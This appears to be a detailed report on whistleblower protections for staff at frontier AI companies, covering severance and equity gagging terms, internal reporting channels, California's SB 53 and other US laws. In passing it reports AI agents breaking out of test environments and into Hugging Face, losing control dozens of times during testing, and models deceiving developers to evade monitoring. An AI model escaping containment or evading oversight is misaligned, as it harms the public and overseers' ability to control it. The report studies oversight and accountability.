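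Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included it by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had concluded that even this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June 2024. People who had already signed were now free to disclose that they had, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Like OpenAI, Anthropic made an exception for mutual agreements, which it would "continue to honor".

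The statement also expressed regret about earlier agreements, in wording that some readers took to mean the secrecy terms had merely been unclear. In the discussion below McCandlish's statement, a former employee replied that the agreement had been "very explicit" that its existence was secret. Anthropic released both this person and Nanda.

Anthropic paid people extra for their silence, while OpenAI threatened to take away what they had already earned. Anthropic's offer was much less coercive, because an employee who turned it down was no worse off. The effect on the public was similar, though, because in both cases outsiders couldn't know that a former employee had a contractual reason not to criticize the company.

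### What has changed since

AI companies rarely publish the contracts their staff sign, so outsiders must piece together the terms used in 2025 and 2026 from company statements and from people who leave. OpenAI told the senators in its July 2024 letter that its employee handbook lets staff report to any national, federal, state or local government agency. Senator Warren's office asked whether the handbook or the employment agreement would prevail if they conflicted. Many handbooks state that they are not contracts, so an employee should read the signed agreement too before relying on the handbook.

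Even without a clause about criticism, equity affects when people leave and what they risk by talking. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that shares there vest only after six months and that he had left after four. Anyone who left that early would have lost the same shares, so Anthropic did not punish Coxon for speaking. But if he had stayed and kept quiet for two more months, he would have received shares worth a lot of money. He still held equity in OpenAI.

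Former employees may also be unable to sell their vested equity. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) in July that his equity was still locked up and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it", since it made up a huge proportion of his net worth. Someone in his position may keep quiet even if the company has promised never to retaliate. Anthropic's listing should weaken this pressure on its former staff, because they can sell on the stock market without waiting for the company to arrange a buyer, once any temporary post-listing ban on sales has ended.

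OpenAI and Anthropic gave up their old terms voluntarily. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose those terms, and another AI company could propose equally broad ones. In California, SB 53 has since barred terms that prevent reports of catastrophic risk.

### Which promises the law will not enforce

American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, but several laws make exceptions. Each exception depends on what the employee reveals and to whom.

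SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule through the wording of its contracts alone. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over agreements that had no exception for reports to the SEC. The rule also applies to private companies. That same year Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards, a term similar to the one described in the fourth allegation against OpenAI.

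The rule helps only if the concern involves securities law. An unsafe model is not a securities violation by itself. But if the company in the earlier example told investors that it had finished a four-week test when it had stopped after nine days, the engineer could report that to the SEC, and the company could not lawfully use the confidentiality agreement to prevent it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose trade secrets to government officials or lawyers, but not to the press. They must make the disclosure in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act requires employers to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. It is worth checking whether the notice is missing, because an employer that omits it cannot collect extra damages or legal fees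 from the employee under the Act.

The immunity does not clearly cover an employee who reports a danger when no law has been broken. Its text refers to liability under trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract, and the employee would then have to argue that public policy forbids the claim. The employee may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a company's lawsuit against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because it did not yet have enough facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

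California's limits are wider in that they can also protect someone who talks to a newspaper. The state's general whistleblower law bars employers from adopting policies that stop staff from reporting violations to the government. Since 2022, its Silenced No More Act has also required separation agreements that restrict what people say about their workplace to let them discuss "unlawful acts in the workplace" with anyone. The Act's best-known uses concern harassment and discrimination, but it also covers other conduct that the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. A court would have to decide whether misleading the public about a safety test counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace", and an engineer would be taking a risk by assuming it does. The Act also lets companies protect trade secrets and confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

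The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board had held the opposite three years earlier, and its view tends to change with the party in power. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, which excludes many senior researchers.

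The danger an AI model poses to the public may not count as a working condition. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labour dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. AI engineers who call their company's model unsafe could face the same objection unless they connect the danger to their own work, for instance by complaining that managers punish testers who report bad results.

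The company can still enforce much of the agreement. If an employee gives a journalist confidential evidence of a danger that is serious but lawful, none of these laws clearly protects the employee. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement on public policy grounds, as courts sometimes do for genuine whistleblowers. LawAI argues that the agreement can deter people anyway, because few employees will risk a lawsuit on the chance that a judge sides with them.

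### Signing and refusing, in numbers

Suppose the engineer who built the shortened safety test decides to leave with $3 million in vested equity. That is two years of awards at OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million per employee, a figure Fortune (2026) takes from the Wall Street Journal. A few very large awards may inflate that average.

Under terms like OpenAI's before May 2024, the engineer would risk the whole $3 million by refusing to sign. If the engineer sees a 20% chance that the company will carry out its threat, refusing has an expected cost of $600,000. Exclusion from share sales would be expensive even if the company cancelled no equity. If exclusion delayed the sale by four years, and the engineer discounts future money at 10% a year, the equity would be worth $3 million ÷ 1.1⁴, or about $2.05 million today, a loss of about $950,000.

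Now suppose the company leaves vested equity alone but offers $150,000 in severance to departing employees who promise not to criticise it. By refusing, the engineer would lose exactly $150,000, a twentieth of the sum at risk before, and would be certain to keep the equity.

| | Leaver who signs | Leaver who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Money under the old OpenAI terms | Keeps $3 million | Could lose up to $3 million |
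| Money under severance-only terms | $3.15 million | $3 million |
| Says in public, from published facts, that the company rushes its safety tests | Breaks the non-disparagement agreement | Free to do so |
| Shows the SEC the test logs as evidence that the company misled investors | The contract cannot lawfully prevent it | The contract cannot lawfully prevent it |
| Gives a journalist the test logs | Breaks both agreements | Breaks the confidentiality agreement |

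Refusing to sign preserves an employee's right to criticise the company in public, but little else. That right matters to someone like Kokotajlo, who wanted to argue about the direction of a whole industry. It matters less to this engineer, whose most damaging fact is how early the test stopped. Because that fact comes from confidential logs, the engineer cannot safely give it to a newspaper even after refusing to sign, but can take it to the SEC either way.

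## Raising a concern inside the company

An employee who raises a concern with the employer does not break a confidentiality agreement, because the employer already owns the information. But whichever internal route the employee uses, someone on the company's payroll or board decides whether the report goes further.

### From a manager to the board

Most concerns go first to a line manager, who may be the only person to hear them. The manager can suppress a spoken concern by doing nothing, and no record of it will exist. A follow-up email creates a record, but it sits on the company's servers, and dismissed employees usually lose access to their email the same day. Taking a copy home is risky. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) classes taking documents outside the company's computer systems as theft, "unless protected by law". A private note of who heard what and when, with no technical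 content, is much safer.

Safety researchers face an extra difficulty because finding dangers is their job. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn that an employer may deny them whistleblower protection by arguing that they were "merely doing their job". That argument should be harder to make against an email that openly raises a safety concern and asks for a decision than against a line in a weekly test report.

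The next option is a safety or security team, where several specialists will probably read the report and log it in a ticket or a risk assessment, so one person can't bury it just by staying silent. Whoever controls the launch date can still overrule the team. OpenAI staff told The New York Times that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026).

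The legal department keeps good records, but its client is the company. It can treat a conversation with an employee as privileged, which may let the company withhold the record if the employee later sues. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. But SEC rules require a lawyer who represents a listed company before the SEC and finds credible evidence of a serious breach of securities law to tell the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If they do not respond properly, the lawyer must go to the board or one of its committees.

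A hotline leaves a better record for the employee, since each report becomes a dated case that somebody has to close. But the compliance staff who usually read the reports could suppress one by marking it too vague to investigate. OpenAI says it cannot see who sent an anonymous report to its hotline, the Integrity Line, though it can exchange messages with the sender. The contents may still identify the sender. If the engineer who built the four-week biological weapons test reports that managers stopped it after nine days, only a handful of people could have written the report.

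Directors can overrule the chief executive, and managers cannot easily alter a board committee's minutes, but it is hard for employees to reach the committee. Federal law requires the audit committees of companies listed in the United States to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. That rule covers Alphabet, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic, but it does not extend to complaints that a model is dangerous. Google's code of conduct goes further, letting staff write anonymously to Alphabet's audit committee about misconduct by the chief executive, the chief executive's direct reports or a senior vice-president. The letters go to Google's own headquarters, so whether they reach the committee may depend on who opens them.

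### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superhuman AI, took a security concern to directors himself in 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments stealing its most important secrets, and that colleagues and some senior managers had found it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the directors pressed management about security, management was unhappy, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

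OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, the stated reason was that he had leaked information by sending a brainstorming document on safety to three outside researchers for comment. He called this normal practice and thought he had removed anything sensitive. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. Her account conflicts with his sequence of events, unless the two sides mean different incidents.

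Aschenbrenner does not deny sharing the document, so OpenAI had a possible ground for discipline unrelated to the memo. Whether the memo turned a warning into a dismissal depends on what was said in a private conversation. The earlier warning is more troubling for anyone thinking of writing to a board. If he describes it correctly, OpenAI punished an employee for giving directors information they needed to supervise the company.

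### What the companies have published

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories. It asks AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first, and then figures on how well their systems work. An early table in *AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal for the campaign, shows that of six companies, only OpenAI had published its policy and none had published results. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025.

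AIWI also sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, and judged that the company's January 2026 policy revision at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much the campaign influenced the changes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, which owns DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of the code of conduct, other Google policies or the law |
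| Anonymous reports | Yes, with messages in both directions | Yes, through an outside firm's software | Yes, but the reporter must check back for questions |
| Who handles a report | Compliance, sometimes with security or personnel staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal departments, such as Ethics & Business Integrity |
| Retaliation | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Route to the board | Through Compliance, which decides what to pass on | Complaints about the officer go to the president, who is a director | By post to the audit committee, about the most senior executives only |

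OpenAI's policy is the most detailed, but it handles reports of misconduct and "AI safety concerns" very differently. OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, and aims to acknowledge them within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It reviews AI safety concerns but expressly does not consider this a formal investigation, and its only promise about timing is that Compliance will tell the reporter when the review is over. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are deciding with enough information, which is a less demanding test than whether they decided well.

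If the engineer with the shortened test worked at OpenAI, the report could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI's policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, but it lists an *intentional* violation of a safety policy as misconduct. The engineer has a manager's message about the launch date, which is evidence of intent, and should therefore report misconduct so that the report gets an investigator and a deadline.

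The investigator would not be fully independent. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, but its investigators are company staff, and they take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. Compliance and the experts it consults decide whether a safety concern reaches the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found no appeal process and no direct route to that committee for an employee who disagrees.

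Anthropic's published policy is much narrower, covering only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's commitments on testing and safeguards. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the policies on other misconduct remain private. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Complaints about Kaplan's conduct go to the president, Daniela Amodei, also a co-founder, and an employee could reasonably doubt that one founder would investigate another impartially. Anthropic has, however, committed to internal and external reviews of how well it follows the policy, a commitment AIWI calls a first among frontier developers. Anthropic also runs an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions, but it describes only the Responsible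 Scaling channel as anonymous.

Google DeepMind had no published whistleblowing policy of its own in January 2026. Google's code of conduct would cover violations of a safety policy, but it does not obviously cover a danger that breaks no rule. Employees, contractors and interns can all use Alphabet's helpline. The company cannot contact anonymous reporters, so those who never log in again may miss a question they needed to answer to keep the case open.

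Meta and xAI have published too little to compare. AIWI counted Meta among the companies that had released nothing or only fragments. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). That is a weak reason, since OpenAI published its policy, which also applies only to people who work for it. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of an incident, but the list does not identify who receives the report.

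Broad exceptions can weaken the promises against retaliation. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone who spoke up, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a hostile manager could describe almost any bad review that way. Courts also may not enforce these promises. AIWI points out that American technology companies normally employ people "at will", so they can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that an internal policy does not usually change this.

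### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 has made part of this compulsory. Large frontier developers must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that it has broken the Act. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, sets two intervals:

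- every month, the company must update the person who reported on its investigation and on what it has done; and
- at least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

These intervals suit problems that develop slowly. If a launch is ten days away, the engineer's first monthly update could arrive nearly three weeks after the release. If the engineer reports at a random point in the quarter, there is about a one-in-nine chance (10 days out of 91) that the directors' next summary is due before the launch.

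The quarterly rule is still an improvement, because management can no longer decide whether directors see a report. AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports. The company must provide both anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know to expect them.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses. The Act does not define "reasonable", so a company could have the channel run by its own lawyers or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. The Act also does not forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" what they report to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a poorly grounded fear could therefore use the channel properly, lose their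 anonymity and have no claim under the Act's own retaliation rule.

It is also hard to tell which companies have this duty. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and companies rarely publish how much computing they used. In January 2026, LawAI thought OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests. That same month, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to Californian and EU safety rules.

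### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which saw the emails, reported on them that September in an article also published by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

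OpenAI's executives replied to the employees but overruled them, reportedly because of the schedule. Executives at a company of OpenAI's size must receive many warnings that come to nothing, so it would be unfair to judge them only by what happened later. But a release date would have been a poor reply even if no breach had followed, because it does not answer the claim that nobody is watching the tests. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, goes much further and calls for OpenAI to replace its management.

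Better monitoring might have prevented the breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October OpenAI said it had replayed the events through its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This result is encouraging but may overstate how well the system works, since OpenAI knew by then what it was looking for. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

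Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the emails on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings.

How the employees raised their concern may have mattered. OpenAI expects managers to escalate concerns promptly, but an email to an executive does not automatically open a case with Compliance. Such an email also probably does not count as a disclosure through SB 53's anonymous process, so a company could leave it out of the quarterly report to directors. Sending the same warning through the hotline would take the employee a few minutes and create a case that somebody has to close.

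### Whether internal reporting works

AIWI cites SEC figures from 2021 in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised the problem inside their company. The SEC's count includes people who understood that a supervisor already knew about the problem, so the share who actually raised it was probably somewhat lower. Like Beri and Baker's 30 cases, the figure also leaves out anyone whose manager fixed the problem, so it doesn't measure how often internal reports succeed.

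AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had first reported internally. This figure counts people who suffered reprisals, while the earlier figure counts people who won awards, so the two can't be combined to measure the risk of retaliation. If they described the same population, internal reporters would be about six times as likely as others to suffer it. A higher risk for internal reporters is still plausible, since an employer cannot punish a report it doesn't know about. People who report only internally also have less legal protection. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, does not protect someone who has not reported to the SEC.

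The best evidence in favour of internal reporting systems comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained more than a million reports that employees of American listed companies had made through NAVEX, the hotline firm that Anthropic uses. They found that companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In an earlier summary of the research, they associated a one-standard-deviation increase in reporting with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years.

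This is a correlation, and a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Also, most hotline reports concern personnel matters such as harassment, which a compliance officer can investigate without knowing how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Still, the finding suggests that an AI company should not treat a lack of hotline reports as a good sign. Outsiders cannot check which companies receive few reports, because as of December 2025 no major AI company regularly published the figures, though Anthropic had informally shared some with METR, an independent evaluator.

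### Signs that a channel is failing

Before reporting a concern, staff can check whether the internal channel works by asking how many reports the hotline received last year, who investigates a complaint about the head of compliance, and whether directors read the reports themselves or only management's summary. If nobody can answer, the channel probably does little in practice. If the hotline receives almost no reports, it is more likely that staff have stopped trusting it than that the company has no problems.

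The clearest bad sign after a report is a reply that does not address the danger, like the one the two OpenAI employees described. It is also worrying when the company cares more about who wrote the report, or whom they told, than about whether it is right. Aschenbrenner's formal warning would be an example if his account is accurate. A less obvious bad sign is when someone reports a broken rule and the company calls the matter a "business decision" that the right people have already made. That may be true, but the reporter should ask who made the decision and whether they had seen the evidence.

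Missed deadlines matter too, but the engineer with ten days left cannot wait for a 30-day update to find out that nobody is reading. The engineer would do better to ask in the first message for a named person to reply by the third day, and to consult an independent lawyer in the meantime, as AIWI recommends for any high-stakes concern. If no reply comes, the engineer still has a week to approach a regulator.

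## Reporting to the authorities in the United States

If nobody answers the internal report, the engineer whose managers cut short the biological weapons test has about a week to take it to a government agency. No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. As LawAI explains, Congress has protected particular groups, such as railway workers who report breaches of rail safety law. It has not yet passed a whistleblower law for employees of AI companies. A fired employee whom no statute covers can still argue in court that the dismissal violated public policy, but the results are unpredictable.

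AI staff therefore depend on state law and on federal laws that Congress wrote to protect investors and public money. Seven laws are most likely to apply.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Belief required | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A violation of law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe | Damages, legal fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000 paid to the employee |
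| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe | A court order, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
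| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Shareholder fraud, some other frauds, breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, a member of Congress, or a superior | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of listed or private companies | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC, before any retaliation | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double lost pay |
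| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud against the federal government | A court, the government, or the employer | None in the text, but courts generally expect a reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double lost pay |
| Federal contractor laws | Employees of federal contractors and subcontractors | Wrongdoing on a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | An inspector general, a member of Congress, or a responsible manager, among others | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |

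The belief standards are more similar than they sound. Ganz and Koch describe a reasonable belief as one that a person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. None of the seven laws clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist.

### California's general law

California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) matters most to AI staff because it covers every industry and most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation.

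The protection applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so it covers a safety tester at an AI company whose job includes reporting problems. It also covers employees whom the company wrongly suspects of reporting something and those who refuse to take part in an illegal act. It bars a new employer from punishing someone for a report made in an earlier job, which is useful in the AI industry because researchers often move between competitors.

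The section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secret information. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials protects the employee from a lawsuit, but it does not clearly prevent the employer from dismissing them. An engineer who reports a shortened test should therefore describe what happened and leave out how the model works.

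The larger limitation is that somebody must have broken a law, or at least appeared to. Safety concerns can fit this requirement awkwardly, as a lawsuit against xAI shows. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, sued under section 1102.5 in June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that he complained from December 2024 that xAI gave safety too few resources, and later warned that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless". Kim says Ba dismissed him on 15 September 2025, the week Kim was due to present his work on Grok's biases to the company's leaders.

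These are one side's allegations. Even if they are all true, Kim must connect his warnings to a law, so the complaint argues that Grok's answers could breach rules on weapons control and arms proliferation, among others. A court might accept that he reasonably believed this at the time. It might instead decide that he was warning about a danger and that his lawyers found the laws afterwards.

The complaint also alleges that Ba misrepresented a different model to avoid tests that EU law required, which would be a much clearer breach of a safety rule. But section 1102.5 lists only federal, state and local law, so an employee who reported it would probably need to find an American law that the same conduct broke.

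### What SB 53 adds

California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks after Kim's dismissal. Unlike section 1102.5, the Act protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken a law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits this protection to "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to judge or deal with the risk of what it calls critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the theft of a model that leads to injury or loss of property, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

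LawAI thinks a court could read this definition broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only specialists in catastrophic risk. The engineer who built the biological weapons test should qualify on either reading. Kim might not have qualified, since he led a team that built research tools and pursued safety alongside that work.

To find out whether they are covered, employees can look at what the company sends them. The Act requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year. A company that has sent someone the yearly notice and received an acknowledgement would struggle to argue later that the person was not covered.

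The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident above the Act's catastrophic threshold (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage). The model must contribute to the incident by:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
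- evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold applies to the size of each incident, which can produce odd results. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people may qualify, if a court accepts that 1% is a "material" risk, but a near-certainty of 49 deaths does not. A model that helps 20 different poisoners kill ten people each also does not qualify, even though 200 people die, because no single incident kills more than 50.

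The list of causes narrows the definition further. LawAI points out that a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition excludes a model that helps a criminal gang shut down a power grid, regardless of the damage. It also excludes help with conventional explosives, which would have left half of Kim's warning unprotected.

The Act also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. A company could claim this exclusion for many biological weapons results, since much of the underlying science is in journals. A good reply is that an AI model may be able to teach an amateur who cannot follow the journals, and that the test measures this help.

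### Whom SB 53 lets employees tell

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the Act doesn't make clear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", or whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The ambiguity about the Attorney General hardly matters, because the U.S. Attorney General is surely a federal authority. The ambiguity about Congress is more serious, so an employee would be safer reporting to a federal agency.

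SB 53 does not protect an employee who warns California's Office of Emergency Services about a catastrophic danger, even though companies must report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days. But section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells the office that the company failed to report an incident, because that failure is a violation of law.

Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during their initial review. This confidentiality may not last through a full investigation. The committee's account contradicts LawAI's criticism that California's external channels lack any duty of confidentiality.

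SB 53 better protects the company's secrets once a report arrives. The public cannot obtain employees' reports through California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, security and public safety. SB 53's own ban on retaliation, unlike section 1102.5, has no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee who must include technical detail to explain a danger has a stronger position under SB 53.

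### The ban on gagging terms

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports. Because the ban covers enforcement, a company cannot use a confidentiality agreement from 2023 to block a protected report today. A separate clause bars new contracts that would stop covered employees from reporting ordinary violations under section 1102.5.

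The Act voids a restriction in a confidentiality agreement only so far as it blocks a report to one of the permitted recipients, so the company can still enforce the same agreement against an employee who gives the same facts to a newspaper. The lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, writing for Bloomberg Government, go further than the text when they describe the Act as banning confidentiality agreements that would bar employees from speaking publicly.

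Employees outside the covered group have weaker protection. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports to the government, but it does not mention contracts. A court might well treat a standard confidentiality agreement as a policy. An employee in sales would need to make that argument, but safety staff would not, because SB 53 also covers contracts.

### Enforcement, and the first year

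An employee who suffers retaliation has to sue. The state can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for misleading the public about catastrophic risk or for failing to follow its own safety framework, but this fine does not cover retaliation. LawAI notes that the penalty for retaliation remains the $10,000 in section 1102.5. That is 0.002% of the Act's $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers.

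The cost of losing a lawsuit might deter a company more, but lawyers disagree about what an employee could win. Ronickher and Rothberg criticise SB 53 for not expressly letting whistleblowers recover lost pay or compensation for distress. LawAI expects that they could win damages anyway, and the Act leaves all other California remedies available. An employee who reported a violation can also sue under section 1102.5. The omission matters most to employees who reported a lawful danger, whom SB 53 newly protects, because they cannot sue under that section.

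SB 53's most useful remedy may be a fast temporary order. A judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated must grant an appropriate one, which could reinstate the employee, and the company cannot suspend it by appealing. The judge must also consider whether letting the retaliation stand would deter colleagues from speaking up. At trial, the Act puts much of the burden of proof on the company.

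No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how many people have used the Act, because reports are confidential and employees who face no retaliation have no reason to sue. The first official figures are due in January 2027, when the Attorney General must begin publishing anonymised information about employees' reports each year.

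Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn accuse the company of punishing them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes. For a claim under SB 53, each of them would have to identify a particular report to a permitted recipient about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, because being outspoken is not enough.

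California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The cover page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that the state can seek only fines under SB 53, while nuisance law lets a court order a company to stop a dangerous practice.

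That choice could matter to whistleblowers because LawAI had worried that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a report of a danger that breaks no law. If the court accepts that unsafe testing can be a public nuisance, the Attorney General will have a way to act on at least some of these reports. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The Attorney General's office has already tried to get that information by subpoena, so an insider who has it could help.

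Officials must also understand the reports they receive. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch report that every respondent to an AIWI survey of frontier company staff had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people responded. By then, the Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert, but a single complicated case could overwhelm one expert.

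### New York's broader test

New York's section 740 protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of victims and does not limit the danger to listed causes. LawAI notes that serious harm to even one person can be enough, whereas the threshold under SB 53 is 51 people.

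The section covers former employees and individual contractors, and its definition of a public body includes Congress and state legislatures. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. They do not have to if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that a supervisor already knows and will not act. An engineer whose managers stopped the test could rely on the second exception.

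The section doesn't cover most AI staff because it protects only people who work in New York. Several frontier developers have offices there, so two colleagues who send the same warning about the same model could have quite different rights depending on where they work.

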